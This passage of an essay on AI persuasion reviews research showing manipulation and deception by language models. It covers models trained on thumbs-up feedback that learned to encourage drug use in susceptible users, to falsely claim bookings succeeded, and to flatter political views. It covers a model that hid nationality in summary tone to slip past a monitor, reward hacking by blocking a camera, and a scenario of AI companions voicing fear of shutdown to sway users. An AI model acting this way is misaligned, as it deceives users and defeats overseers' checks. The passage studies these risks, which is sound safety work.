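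where k is the expected value of the highest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 memos, k is about 2.5. With invented values of 1 point for σ, 20 points for s and 1,000 readers per memo, the gain is about 2.1 points. The model that wrote the memos only had to write 100 different ones.

That test needs 100,000 readers, which is a good reason to simulate them instead. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a particular user of a Chinese-language platform will react to a post. The researchers started with 636 million records of users liking, sharing, disliking and commenting. The model predicts engagement rather than changes of opinion. But a campaign could use a similar system to choose messages, and the chatbot delivering them would not need its own model of the audience.

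Training can also do the optimising in advance, as with the reward model in the largest trial, or a human team can do it, as when a lobbyist decides to approach the whip first. In either case, the model that talks to the legislator can be purely reactive.

A model that only answers the current message avoids one danger, because it has no lasting goal to defend and a human team can stop the campaign or explain it to investigators. But the campaign still has a goal, and the danger now comes from whoever chooses it. Kokotajlo expects political and religious movements to use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, which would make members' beliefs harder to change. He expects gradual progress and no mass insanity, but he worries that society would become worse at noticing and solving problems, including the dangers of AI.

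The case I find hardest to classify is one where nobody reads the messages. A company could set up software that tests messages, retrains the model on the most successful ones and sends out the new version every week. No step in this loop involves planning ahead, but the loop keeps pushing towards the same result for as long as it runs.

A company's software could even come to resist its own shutdown. Barnes imagines companies using AI companions to turn the public against regulation, by having each companion tell its user that it is afraid of being shut down. Software that kept whichever messages led users to stay subscribed might end up sending the same message without anyone intending it.

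### Manipulation learned from a thumbs up

Training can produce manipulation with hardly any lookahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to get a thumbs up from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. After each round, an algorithm made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The model had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

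Within a few rounds it had learned different habits in different settings:

- When users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked hearing encouragement, it encouraged them.
- When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
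- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever they seemed to believe.

In the first setting, the researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to pick out these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. This manipulation was targeted, but the model didn't need to ask a question or prepare for a later turn.

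Manipulation that the model learned in one situation also appeared consistently in similar ones, and often in quite different ones. This kind of transfer is one of the properties that make an open-ended agent worrying, and it can appear in a system with almost no lookahead.

Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

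Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, and these did not produce significantly more harm than conversations of one or two. This isn't good evidence that long horizons are harmless, because the training became unstable. A larger limitation is that the researchers simulated the users and set them up to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback but not how often real users would give it.

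A later experiment removed conversation altogether. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In one version they also trained the models to predict what the readers would think. These are some of the results for that version:

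| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Bad behaviour increased in nine out of ten cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Several of the increases are small in absolute terms. For example, deceptive marketing rose from 2.3% to 2.6% of sales pitches, which El and Zou report in their summary as a 14% rise.

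They also checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulated readers had predicted. This single check measured only stated preferences between product descriptions, but it suggests that a campaign could sometimes optimise its messages on a simulated audience and have them work on real people.

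Neither experiment supports the third step, because neither model needed the planning of an open-ended agent. But the experiments suggest that persuaders could be unsafe even if the step is false. A reactive model can mislead people, and the pressure to win that makes it persuasive can also make it less honest, much as the most persuasive political models made less accurate claims.

### Training a persuader not to look ahead

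If long plans are the danger, developers can try to train systems that don't learn them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for AI agents in general, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing what happens next.

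A persuader trained this way would learn to pick the reply a that maximises

E[bₜ − bₜ₋₁ | hₜ, a] + A(hₜ, a),

where A is the overseer's approval. The formula is the planning persuader's, with A in place of V(hₜ₊₁). Ordinary training can learn V from whatever worked, including tricks that nobody understands. A only rewards preparation whose purpose the overseer can see.

In the example with two kinds of legislator, arguing gains 3 points immediately and asking a question gains 0. The later gains are truly worth 5 points after arguing and 10 after asking. The persuader will ask first if the overseer's approval for asking is more than 3 points higher than for arguing. The true difference is 5, so the overseer can undervalue the question by almost 2 points and the persuader will still choose the better plan.

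Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks that resemble hiding something from an overseer. In one, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only that summary. They had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the system that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this.

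MONA's protection has three serious gaps when a model is trained to persuade. One is that it does nothing to stop manipulation that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, encouraging a drug user or lying about a booking got an immediate thumbs up, so short-horizon training would probably have taught the model the same habits. It might have helped in the setting where the model left out the drawbacks of smoking, because much of the reward came in a later turn.

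MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to make its replies look more useful to the overseer than they are. This is a particular problem for a system whose whole purpose is to persuade.

The approval also must not come from real results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the task, the hidden signals about nationality returned. This rules out some of the easiest ways to build an overseer for a persuader. A reward model trained on the outcomes of thousands of conversations, like the one in the largest trial, might reward manipulative openings because they had worked.

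The drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The usual example is "Move 37" in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose failures are still limited enough for developers to catch in other ways.

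There is little evidence on how much performance would be lost in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid game in which a system can cheat by blocking a camera. With perfect approval, published results show the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time and no cheating. When Heath replaced this with approval from a trained model, the system still didn't cheat, but the best version showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so most of the loss may come from too little training.

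If reactive persuaders do nearly as well as planners, a developer gives up little persuasive ability by using short-horizon training, but the training also removes little of the danger. If planning helps a lot, the training matters more as a safeguard, but developers have more reason to avoid it.

### Strong persuaders that are also capable agents

The strongest AI persuaders of 2026 tend to be capable agents too, because companies build general models, and the training that improves their knowledge and writing also improves many other skills. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers, and it can also work through long programming tasks with little supervision.

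This doesn't show that they use an agent's abilities when they persuade. The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o in the largest trial couldn't have run a project for days on its own, and o3 persuaded people in MindGames without the strategy it needed against the bot.

But in practice, a campaign that wants the strongest available persuader will probably get those other abilities whether it needs them or not. The campaign could confine the model to one chat at a time, but someone trying to win a vote would be tempted to let it remember earlier meetings, then read the legislator's public statements and email her staff, and eventually decide whom to contact next. Each of these would make the model more like an open-ended agent, even if the conversations didn't require one.
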